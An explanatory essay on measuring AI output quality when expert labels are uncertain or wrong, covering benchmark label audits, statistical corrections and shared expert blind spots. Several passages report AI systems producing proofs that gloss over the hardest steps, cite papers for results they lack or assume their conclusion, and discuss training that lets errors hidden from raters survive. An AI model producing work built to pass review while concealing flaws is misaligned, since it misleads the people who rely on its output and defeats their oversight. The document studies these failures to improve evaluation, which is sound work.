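For some outputs, no rule can produce a trustworthy label because the evidence doesn't settle the question. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied this problem at Google with consumer-camera photographs of skin conditions. Dermatologists had to choose among 419 conditions without examining the patient or ordering a test. Each listed possible diagnoses, with the most likely first.

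Earlier work had combined the lists by giving each dermatologist's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. The condition with the most points became the reference label. Stutz and colleagues instead kept the uncertainty by using a statistical model to draw 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities for each photograph and scoring the AI systems against all of them.

For example, six dermatologists who graded one photograph were divided mainly between hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Two AI systems each listed three conditions. Both lists included hemangioma, but only one included melanoma. If hemangioma is the single correct answer, both systems get full marks. Under the new method, the list with both conditions contained the most likely diagnosis in every draw, while the list without melanoma contained it in only 70% of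 draws.

For at least a quarter of the photographs, the leading diagnosis changed fairly often between draws. An AI system's measured accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on which draw was treated as the truth. The older single-label method usually gave higher scores. Two systems whose accuracy differs by less than 4 points may therefore switch ranks if the laboratory recruits different dermatologists.

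Discarding the spread of expert grades can also distort claims about reliability. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) reports a test of AI systems designed to list enough conditions to cover the experts' diagnoses 72% of the time. When researchers calibrated the lists on voted labels, coverage fell short of that target by 10% on average. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes more generally that if the reference answers are uncertain enough, a real expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. A low score against such labels therefore doesn't show that the expert was careless.

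A laboratory that keeps the distribution still has to make choices. Stutz and colleagues had to decide how much to trust the dermatologists, and they found no correct level of trust, so they reported results for a range. They also tried a second statistical model, under which the system that left out melanoma scored 52% instead of 70% on the same photograph. Both models again assume that the dermatologists err independently.

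The share of experts who object to an output also differs from the probability that the output is wrong. The experts in the earlier table object to 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, so if two out of three object, the chance of an error is 94% rather than 67%. Averaging the votes on Model A's outputs gives a 23% share of "wrong" votes. This summarizes the experts' opinions fairly, but it may not estimate the true error rate any better than the other three figures.

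A laboratory can at least make its choice of rule visible by fixing the main rule before it sees the grades, reporting the raters' error rates under the other rules too, and publishing every expert's grade. OpenAI released all its developers' annotations with SWE-bench Verified, so anyone who thinks one objection should not be enough to exclude a problem can apply a majority vote and see which problems it would restore.

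## Errors in gold labels and how to correct for them

Some reference labels will be wrong whichever adjudication rule a laboratory chooses. Researchers can estimate how many by having experts check the labels again, then use that estimate to partly correct the error rates they calculated from the labels.

Three recent audits examined the gold labels of well-known AI benchmarks. Those labels came from scripts and test programs instead of expert panels, but a faulty label distorts scores in the same way. In each audit, experts reviewed only items that already seemed suspicious, so the findings cannot be generalized to the whole benchmark.

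| Benchmark | Items | Items in the main expert review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench | 1,047 | 50 with large gaps between old and recomputed labels | 10 old labels matched the physician's answer |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that an AI model often failed | 82 flawed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 286 that an automated filter flagged | 249 broken |

### MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench asks a model to read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as the risk of returning to hospital. Its creators used GPT-3.5 to match notes with scores and GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, then wrote scripts to calculate the answers from those facts. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in the 1,047 test labels. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each item without showing it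 the old label, and generally kept a new answer if at least four runs agreed.

Ye and colleagues obtained new labels for 887 items, and 220 of these differed from the original labels by more than 5%. Gemini marked the scores for another 66 items as impossible to calculate from the notes. Based on these 286 items, Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test labels are likely wrong or incomputable.

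Three physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the disputed items, one physician per item, in most cases without seeing either label. Their answers matched 20% of the old labels and 74% of the new ones. The researchers had picked these items from a list ranked by disagreement, so the old labels as a whole are much better than 20% accurate.

The physicians' answers also weaken the claim of "at least" 27%. If the old labels were right as often across all 286 disputed items as they were among those the physicians answered, about 57 would be right and 229 wrong, or 22% of the test set. Errors among the other 761 items could raise that figure, especially among the 160 for which Gemini's runs did not produce a reliable answer. In a separate check, Gemini saw the old labels and their derivation and flagged 279 items. The two totals are close, but the same model may misread a scoring rule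 the same way both times.

Some items have no single right answer. Many notes cover weeks of treatment, and the question doesn't say which day the score is for. To convert a high dose of methadone to its morphine equivalent, a doctor would multiply it by 12 under older US guidance and by 4.7 under the current version. A second physician might reasonably have chosen a different day or conversion factor than the first.

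The researchers also tested how bad labels affect training. They trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 questions, rewarding one for matching the old labels and the other for matching Gemini's new ones. Both copies started at 28% on the physicians' 50 items. Late in training, the copy trained on the old labels averaged 38.4% and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%, a difference of 13.5 percentage points.

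On 50 items, that gain amounts to about seven answers, and the researchers chose those items because the two sets of labels disagreed. The published interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points is too narrow to account for chance in the selection of the 50 items. On the 887 items with new labels, the gain was 8.7 points. Some of that gain may come from learning patterns in Gemini's labeling, because Gemini supplied both the training labels and nearly all the test labels. On three related medical tests, the gain was about one point.

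### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Three developers vetted each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI kept the strictest of their grades. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

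In 49 of the 82, the tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, a correct solution failed unless it named a function "get_annotation". In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others. The remaining seven had other faults.

If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16.4%) were flawed. The audit provides no estimate for the other 362. It would be wrong to apply the 59.4% to them, because tests that reject correct code are likely to be concentrated among problems that models fail. Problems with overly lenient tests would rarely have entered the sample, because those tests let models pass. The audit therefore mostly found tests that rejected correct code, and it can't show how often tests accepted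 wrong code.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of all 731. They judged each task independently before they could use the automated analysis, and this should have reduced anchoring.

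The other 445 tasks had no such review. OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% lies between the two counts for the flagged tasks, so OpenAI effectively assumes that few of the unflagged tasks are broken. If 10% of the unflagged tasks were broken, the engineers' total would rise to about 294, or 40% of all tasks. Reviewing a random sample of 50 unflagged tasks would have tested this assumption. If reviewers had found no faults in the sample, the likely number of broken tasks among the 445 would have been at most about 32.

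Models also pass some broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587, but the engineers' count leaves at most 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some had tests that accepted incomplete work, the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the published solution. OpenAI found signs of such memorisation in every leading model it tested on SWE-bench Verified.

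Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published the findings of both audits but not the label for each task. Outsiders therefore cannot exclude the faulty tasks and rescore the models. Ye and colleagues did release their labels, so others can check their 27% figure. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset.

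### The Rogan and Gladen correction

An audit can also measure how often a panel makes each kind of mistake, and researchers can use those rates to correct the panel's results. Rogan and Gladen published the formula for this correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders, and the same algebra works for experts.

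Let w be the true share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of wrong outputs that the panel catches, and c the share of right outputs that it clears. The outputs that the panel flags are the wrong ones it catches plus the right ones it flags by mistake. The flagged share f is therefore:

f = s × w + (1 − c) × (1 − w)

Collecting the terms that contain w gives:

f = (s + c − 1) × w + (1 − c)

Solving for w gives the correction:

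w = (f − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

The formula subtracts the false-alarm rate, 1 − c, then scales up the remainder to allow for missed errors. If a panel catches 80% of wrong outputs, clears 95% of right ones and flags 14% of all outputs, the estimated error rate is (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 12%. In 1,000 outputs, 120 would be wrong, and the panel would catch 96 of them and flag 44 of the 880 right ones. If the same panel flags only 6%, the estimate is 0.01 / 0.75, or 1.3%, and about 49 of the 60 flags are false alarms.

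The same correction can reconcile panels with different thresholds. In the earlier example, where 8.6% of approvals were wrong, the panel that judged each item as a whole reported 8.9% and the panel that listed every flaw reported 22%. With each panel's error rates, the formula gives 8.6% for both.

Lee and colleagues also show when the uncorrected figure is too high or too low. For the panel with rates of 80% and 95%, the figure is too high when less than 20% of outputs are wrong, because false alarms then outnumber missed errors. It is too low above 20%, and at exactly 20% the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

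That happens to be the share of approved outputs that were wrong in the opening example, where raters approved 120 wrong outputs and 480 right ones. This panel would flag 96 of the wrong outputs and 24 of the right ones, for a total of 120, and would correctly report 20%. Among the 400 rejected outputs, however, it would flag 230 when 280 were wrong. The laboratory would then calculate a false approval rate of 120 / 350, or 34%, when the true rate is 30%. Correcting the approved and rejected groups separately recovers the true counts of 120 and 280 wrong outputs, and therefore the true rate of 30%.

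The correction works here because the panel has the same error rates in both groups. But mistakes that fooled the raters are probably harder for experts to catch too. If the panel caught 70% of the wrong outputs that raters approved and 84% of the wrong outputs they rejected, it would still catch 80% overall, but the formula would give a false approval rate of 26%. The uncorrected figure would be 31%, which is closer to the true 30%. The laboratory should therefore measure the panel's error rates separately for approved and rejected outputs where it can.

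The correction also requires estimates of s and c. The laboratory can estimate them from control items, but if the planted flaws are easier to find than the model's own mistakes, it will overestimate s and so underestimate the number of wrong outputs. A slower, better-equipped panel can check a random sample instead, but the correction won't remove errors that both panels make.

### Uncertainty near the false-alarm rate

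When few outputs are wrong, most flags are false alarms, and the estimate depends heavily on the exact false-alarm rate. The table uses the same panel. The last row assumes that the laboratory has 1,000 outputs to grade and that it measures the panel's error rates on 100 flawed and 100 sound control items.

| | 14% flagged | 6% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated wrong share | 12% | 1.3% |
| Estimate if the panel clears 94% of right outputs | 10.8% | 0% |
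| Estimate if the panel clears 96% of right outputs | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Approximate 95% interval | 6% to 18% | 0% to 7% |

Both estimates have a margin of about six percentage points, which is half of an estimate of 12% but more than four times an estimate of 1.3%. If the panel flags less than 5% of outputs, the formula gives a negative share, which can only mean that the false-alarm estimate is too high or that the panel flagged unusually few by chance.

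Grading 10,000 outputs instead of 1,000 would leave the upper limit for the second estimate at about 7%, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the sound control items. Using 500 sound controls instead of 100 lowers the limit to 4.5%. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of controls gives about three sound items for every flawed one when the panel flags 14%, and about eight when it flags 6%.

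*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used the formula on 65,704 pairs of criticisms, with GPT-5.4 deciding whether each pair was similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper applied these rates to the larger set, on the stated assumption that they stayed the same throughout.

The check found only three false alarms in 94, so a difference of one or two can greatly change the corrected share when matches are rare. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of the pairs in a group similar, the corrected share would be 2.2%. With one false alarm in the check instead of three, it would be 4.6%, and with five it would be zero. The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals by repeatedly simulating the two error rates. A laboratory that corrects its results but treats the error rates as exact would publish intervals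 that are much too narrow.

### Dividing by the human baseline

METR used a simpler correction, dividing the AI models' acceptance rates by the human rate of 68%. The result is easy to defend as a comparison with people, since a score of 50% means the maintainers accepted the model's changes half as often as the human ones.

Reading the score as the share of AI changes that deserved acceptance requires three stronger assumptions: every human change deserved acceptance, maintainers accept good AI changes at the same 68% rate, and they never accept a bad change. The division is then the same as the Rogan and Gladen correction with no missed errors.

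If maintainers do let some bad changes through, the division over-corrects, because it scales up those mistaken acceptances too. METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected, which limits the problem to bad changes that passed. The effect is still large for weak models, as two invented examples show:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that pass the tests, out of 100 | 50 | 60 |
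| Changes that maintainers accept | 10 | 34 |
| Good changes, dividing by 0.68 | 15 | 50 |
| Good changes, if maintainers accept 10% of bad ones that pass | 9 | 48 |

For the weaker model, the division gives an estimate two thirds too high. It also reduces the apparent improvement between the models from 40 points to 35. Over-correction of this kind could therefore contribute to the slower progress METR found under human review.

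Dividing by the human acceptance rate of 68% also over-corrects if some of the human changes deserved refusal. If 10% were unacceptable and the maintainers refused all of those, they accepted about 76% of the good ones. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would then score 45%, not 50%. Any model with an acceptance rate above 68% would also get an adjusted score above 100%.

The adjustment could also be too small, because maintainers might have recognised human changes already in their project and accepted them more readily, which would raise the baseline. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so a raw score of 34% could become anything from 43% to 63% after adjustment. METR did not include this uncertainty in the intervals around its trends.

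The gap between maintainers and tests was similar under METR's more lenient standard, which gives some support to the main result. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, so dividing by the baseline alters the scores much less. To test the remaining assumption, METR could give the maintainers some changes that pass the tests but contain a known bug, and count how many they accept.

### Combining a few expert labels with many cheap ones

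Experts usually have time to grade only a few outputs, while an AI grader can label all of them cheaply but less accurately. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, developed for scientific data, that combines both kinds of labels. The laboratory first averages the AI grader's labels over the large set. It then measures the AI grader's average error against the expert labels and corrects the average by that amount.

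Suppose an AI grader marks 18% of 10,000 outputs as wrong. Experts grade a separate random sample of 200 from the same source and find 24 wrong, or 12%. The AI grader marks 34 of those 200 as wrong, or 17%, including 22 of the 24 that the experts found. The AI grader is therefore about five percentage points too strict, and the combined estimate of the error rate is 18% minus 5 points, or 13%.

If the laboratory treated all 10,000 AI labels as expert labels, it would report 18% with an interval of less than one point on either side, which excludes both the experts' 12% and the combined 13%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this mistake leads researchers to find effects that don't exist and to plan studies with too few labels.

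The method works with any cheap grader, however biased, as long as the experts grade a random sample. But a poor grader can make the estimate less precise. If the AI grader flipped a coin, the margin would be about eight points, compared with 4.5 points from the experts' 200 labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing a weight, λ, for the cheap labels:

estimate = expert average + λ × (cheap average on the large set − cheap average on the expert sample)

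With λ = 0, the laboratory uses only the expert labels, and with λ = 1 it uses the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. In the example, the estimate is most precise when λ is about 0.62, which gives 12% + 0.62 × 1%, or 12.6%. The margin is then about three points, roughly what the laboratory would get from 420 expert labels without the AI grader. The extra 10,000 labels therefore improve precision about as much as 220 more expert labels would.

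A laboratory could instead spend the 200 expert labels on measuring the AI grader's error rates, then correct for them with the Rogan and Gladen formula. Lee and colleagues calculated when this beats ignoring the AI grader. A grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs has to be at least 85% accurate, and at 85% it helps only when half of the outputs are wrong. At 90% accuracy, it helps when between about 17% and 83% are wrong. None of the seven AI graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found prediction-powered estimates more precise than Rogan and Gladen's for yes-or-no labels.

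Rogan and Gladen's older formula has an advantage when the expert sample contains a different share of wrong outputs from the large set, for example because the sample dates from an earlier model. The formula remains valid as long as the cheap grader's two error rates haven't changed, whereas the prediction-powered estimate is generally biased.

Neither method corrects for the experts' own errors when the laboratory treats their labels as the truth. The 12.6% estimates the share of outputs this panel would call wrong. If the panel catches 80% of wrong outputs and accepts 95% of right ones, a second correction lowers the estimate to about 10% and adds uncertainty from the panel's error rates.

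### When the panel misses more errors in one model's outputs

Panel errors can bias a before-and-after comparison if training changes which errors the model makes, because the panel may then miss a different share of them. Suppose 20% of approved outputs are wrong both before and after training, but the errors are subtler afterward. The panel catches 80% of them before and 60% after, and clears 95% of right outputs each time. It flags 20% of the first model's approved outputs and 16% of the second's, so the model seems to have improved.

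Correcting both figures with the first model's error rates gives estimates of 20% and 14.7%, which increases the false improvement from four points to more than five. The formula divides by s + c − 1, or Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one who guesses. The smaller J is, the more the division enlarges the effect of any mismatch between the assumed and real error rates.

The panel can also understate a rise in the false approval rate. In the earlier example, that rate rose from 30% to 50% after training. To isolate the effect of missed errors, assume that the panel never flags a right output. Suppose it catches 80% of the first model's errors, whether raters approved or rejected them. It then measures the rate correctly as 96 / 320, or 30%. For the second model, suppose it still catches 80 of the 100 wrong outputs that raters rejected, but only 50 of the 100 they approved.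 The measured rate is then 50 / 130, or 38%, so the panel measures a rise of 8 points when the true rise is 20.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions that had an answer key. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but two AI graders were much worse at judging its answers than Qwen 2.5's. One of them, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5.

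| Method, with Mistral Large as the grader | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan and Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan and Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered estimate, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the better model 33 points behind, and its interval did not reveal the error. The second grader's result was −21.8 points. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign but was about ten points too high, and its interval also did not include the true lead.

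A statistical test for unequal error rates will not always detect the problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J between them could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and making a weaker claim when either looks bad.

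An expert panel should have a higher J than these graders, but the laboratory has to check that the panel's J is similar for both models. It can do this by planting flaws in outputs from each model and measuring the panel's error rates separately. With 100 flawed items per model, a difference of less than about 11 points in the catch rate could easily be chance. The planted flaws also have to resemble the mistakes each model makes after its own training, and the laboratory may not know what those are.

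A laboratory can calculate how much the panel's accuracy would have to change between the two rounds of grading to explain an apparent improvement. Suppose the panel flags 14% of a model's approvals as errors before training and 11% after. If the panel catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct approvals, the true error rates are 12% and 8%. But if it caught only 55% of errors after training, the true rate would be 12% both times. A laboratory that can't rule out such a fall in the catch rate can't claim that the model improved.

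## Why experts can agree and still be wrong

Experts can keep agreeing while their catch rate falls, because they may all have begun to miss the same errors. Researchers who study measurement therefore distinguish reliability from validity. Grades are reliable if another expert, or the same expert on another day, would give the same ones, and valid if they are correct. For example, two doctors who both use the outdated factor of 12 to convert high doses of methadone will agree on every patient, but all their conversions will be wrong by current guidance.

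If two experts differ on whether an output is wrong, one of them is mistaken, so two experts who disagree on 30% of outputs must be wrong on at least 15% on average. But agreement sets no upper limit on their error rate, because experts who never disagree could still be wrong every time.

### Two experts with the same blind spot

Suppose a panel grades 100 outputs without knowing that all of them are wrong. Sixty have visible flaws, such as a program that crashes on an empty list, and each expert catches 90% of these. The other 40 have hidden flaws, such as a cited theorem that doesn't quite cover the case, and each expert catches 5% of these. The experts work separately and don't see each other's grades.

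Each expert catches 54 visible flaws and 2 hidden ones, and misses the other 44. Two experts give the same grade to 82% of the outputs with visible flaws (0.9² + 0.1²) and 90.5% of those with hidden flaws (0.05² + 0.95²). Overall, they agree on about 85 of the 100 outputs. They would agree on 51% by chance (0.56² + 0.44²). Kappa is (0.854 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or 0.70, which counts as substantial agreement. If the panel also graded 900 correct outputs and accepted them all, kappa would rise to 0.86.

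If the experts' misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.44², or 19%, of the flaws, and together they would catch 81%. In fact they catch only 63%, because an output that fools one expert will probably fool the other. Adding experts helps little:

| Experts | Flaws that at least one catches | If misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 |
| 2 | 63 | 81 |
| 3 | 66 | 91 |
| 5 | 69 | 98 |

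A panel would need 14 such experts to have an even chance of catching any given hidden flaw. If the panel decided by majority vote, it could never catch more than about 60 of the flaws, however many experts it had, because most of the experts would always miss the hidden ones.

Suppose first-round raters miss mostly the same flaws as the experts, and approve 12 of the outputs with visible flaws and 38 of those with hidden flaws, for a false approval rate of 50%. One expert would catch about 11 of the 12 and 2 of the 38. Even if this expert never marked a correct output wrong, the laboratory would report that raters approved 13 of 56 wrong outputs, or 23%.

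### Inferring the truth from agreement

Methods such as Dawid and Skene's use only the grades, so they cannot detect hidden flaws. Suppose the laboratory adds 900 right outputs to the 100 wrong ones, and each expert mistakenly objects to 5% of the right ones. Experts will then object to outputs with hidden flaws at the same 5% rate, so nothing in the grades distinguishes those outputs from the right ones.

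The method would separate the outputs into a group of 60 that experts object to 90% of the time and a group of 940 that they object to 5% of the time. It would estimate that 6% of the outputs are wrong and that each expert catches 90% of errors, when the true figures are 10% and 56%. More grades from similar experts would make these wrong estimates more precise.

### How training could favour hidden flaws

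These raters approve a fifth of a model's visible errors but nearly all of its hidden ones. Training on their judgments therefore rewards the model much more for removing visible errors than hidden ones, and gives it almost no signal that the hidden ones are errors.

Suppose training cuts the visible errors from 60 to 10 per thousand outputs but leaves the 40 hidden ones unchanged. Total errors fall by half, from 100 to 50, but an expert who had found 56 errors before training would now find 11 and report an 80% drop. Two experts' agreement on the wrong outputs would rise from 85% to 89%, and their kappa would fall only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.67.

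*Human feedback is not gold standard* provides some evidence for a related effect. It reports that assertive wording skews how many factual errors people perceive, and gives preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes outputs disproportionately more assertive. But a careful specialist could learn to ignore tone, so these findings don't establish that training adds errors specialists miss.

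### When kappa is low and the experts are good

Because kappa falls when nearly all the outputs are good, a laboratory can also make the opposite mistake and throw out sound labels. Suppose two experts each catch 80% of wrong outputs and object to 2% of right ones, with unrelated mistakes, and grade two sets of 1,000:

| | 10 outputs wrong | 500 outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs each expert grades correctly | 98% | 89% |
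| Agreement | 96% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.22 | 0.63 |

The experts are equally skilled in both cases. When only ten outputs are wrong, chance agreement is already about 95%, so a handful of mistaken objections is enough to erase most of the experts' possible five-point lead over chance and lower their kappa sharply. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. These experts would look far worse than the pair with the shared blind spot, who scored 0.70 while missing 44% of the flaws.

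The low kappa still matters, because one expert's objections would make a poor list of the model's errors. In the set with ten wrong outputs, each expert objects to about 28 outputs, and only eight of those objections are correct. The labels are good enough, though, to show that the model is rarely wrong. A laboratory can report agreement on approved and rejected outputs separately, or measure agreement on a sample with more wrong outputs.

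In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), experienced assessors rated six counselling sessions. 94% of their paired ratings were within one point of each other, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24. The paper attributes the low alpha to the lack of variation among the six sessions, and the experts' intraclass correlations on other sessions were 0.77 to 0.85. However, the assessors gave exactly the same rating only 42% of the time, so some of the disagreement was probably real.

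Good results on standard measures can also hide poor labels. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, examined ratings of classroom teaching, a task on which agreement among expert raters is low. By the usual measures, some language models seemed to outperform people. Stricter tests found spurious correlations, and racial biases in both the models' and the human raters' labels. A model that has learned the experts' biases will match their labels more closely than a fair model would.

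### Radiologists and a gorilla

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a 2013 experiment in which Drew and colleagues tested whether specialists would notice something large that they weren't looking for. Twenty-four experienced radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. In the last set, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that faded in and out over five images.

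Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked straight at it. If a laboratory had picked three of the 24 at random for a panel, there would have been a 56% chance that all three had missed the gorilla and therefore agreed with each other.

Expertise helped slightly, since *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that none of the novices in the experiment saw the gorilla. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identified five papers on the effect in radiology. Some of them used findings that a doctor would need to know about, such as a large breast mass, whereas a radiologist could reasonably have no habit of looking for a gorilla.

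Radiologists find abnormalities that nobody asked about. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, they are trained to do so and may have specific search strategies for them. This training could also explain why specialists miss the same things, because people who have learned the same checklist tend to overlook whatever is not on it.

People who check text can share a weakness too. For *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), annotators recorded how researchers had produced the data in their papers, and human quality checkers then approved the annotations. A re-check of 100 annotations found that 26% were still wrong. In many of these, the annotator had mistaken human-written labels for a model's. The re-check used GPT-4.1 mini's output, so the model's own mistakes may have affected the figure.

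### Proofs that persuaded the experts

First Proof is a series of tests that give AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In the February 2026 round, anyone could post solutions, and there was no formal grading. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cited feedback from experts and said six of the attempts had a high chance of being correct (The Sociable, 2026).

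OpenAI withdrew one of the six, the attempt at problem 2, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days after the attempts. The official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had convinced the company that the proof was wrong. OpenAI did not report how many experts had read it or for how long, and "a high chance" is weaker than acceptance. Still, specialists' advice had been favourable enough for OpenAI to announce its confidence in a false proof.

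The organisers found some of the other solutions from that round nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. Google's system appeared to solve six problems, but Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that experts disagreed about one of the proofs.

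In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 specialists to referee 39 anonymised AI solutions, with two or three referees reading each. The referees often found solutions that covered the routine steps in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. One solution quoted, as a theorem, essentially the statement it had to prove, attributing it to an earlier paper by the problem's author.

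Such writing is likely to mislead a reader who checks the easy steps and trusts the rest. One rejected solution cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", i.e. outside a set of probability zero. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have found this error hard to isolate, but all three referees recommended rejection. One panel can therefore miss a flaw that another panel with closer knowledge of the subject would notice.

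The referees' success with these errors doesn't show how many others they missed, because the organisers planted no flawed proofs among the 39. One referee judged a proof essentially flawless on a technical level but warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third round, a confident but wrong solution could score below zero, while an admitted partial result scored zero. On a scale from −1 to 1, a solution with a flaw that referees catch 90% of the time would average −0.8, so admitting the gap is better. If they catch the flaw only 5% of the time, the solution would average +0.9. The penalty therefore discourages bluffing only when referees are likely to catch the flaw.

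### Planted flaws

Control items can measure a shared blind spot only if someone thinks to plant the kinds of flaws that experts miss. If the laboratory in the first example planted only visible flaws, it would estimate that each expert catches 90% of errors. From an expert's 56 objections, it would then estimate that 62 outputs were wrong, when all 100 were.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether 12 experts would notice false scores planted among an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers excluded cases where the expert consensus was unclear or the reviewer would have needed knowledge from outside the video. These exclusions kept the test fair, because every planted score was clearly wrong, but they also left out the kinds of error that experts are most likely to miss together.

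Harder controls can come from real mistakes that surfaced late, such as OpenAI's withdrawn proof, or from attempts to prove false statements. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes false statements in its proof tasks, such as one about how to link all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. Several models "proved" it using made-up facts about networks. Any proof of a false statement must contain an error, so the laboratory knows the right verdict even if nobody has located the faulty step. Controls built on false statements cannot test whether a panel would notice a bad proof of a true statement.

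A laboratory can also plant something that reviewers have no reason to look for. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, asked doctors to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a line from the television series *Doctor Who*. An AI-written legal memo with a sentence from a recipe in the middle would similarly test whether panel members read every line, but not whether they understand the law.

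### Experts from different traditions

Experts with different training may miss different things. Suppose the laboratory replaces one of its two experts with an outsider who catches only 60% of the visible flaws but half of the hidden ones. The outsider also catches 56 flaws in all.

| | Same training | Different training |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws each expert catches | 56 | 56 |
| Agreement | 85% | 55% |
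| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Flaws at least one catches | 63 | 79 |

The mixed pair finds more of the errors, but it looks very unreliable when judged by kappa, the usual measure of agreement between raters. A laboratory that selects experts for high kappa would drop the outsider. In a panel of three, a majority vote would usually override the outsider's objections to hidden flaws, so someone has to check each objection on its merits.

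Real outsiders may be less useful than this invented one, and some of their objections will reflect a different view of what makes a good answer. They also can't find a flaw that no one in either tradition knows how to recognise.

### Running the code

Running a program tests its behaviour without asking anyone's opinion, and a crash is hard to dispute. But a test covers only the inputs somebody tries. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, 1,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of finding the failure. Tests also depend on their writer's understanding of the task. If the programmer and the test writer both assume that a list of dates is in order, the program will pass its tests and still fail when a customer's dates are out of order.

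Grading against an answer key has a similar limit. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a language model compared an AI system's results on the third First Proof round with the published answers. According to the paper, these grades compare final statements and do not review the proofs. A system that reached the right conclusion by a false argument would still be marked correct.

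### Machine-checked proofs

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a core program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. A proof with a gap at its hardest step will not pass, however well it reads. The main weakness of the First Proof panels is that they rely on a referee's attention, and Lean removes that need.

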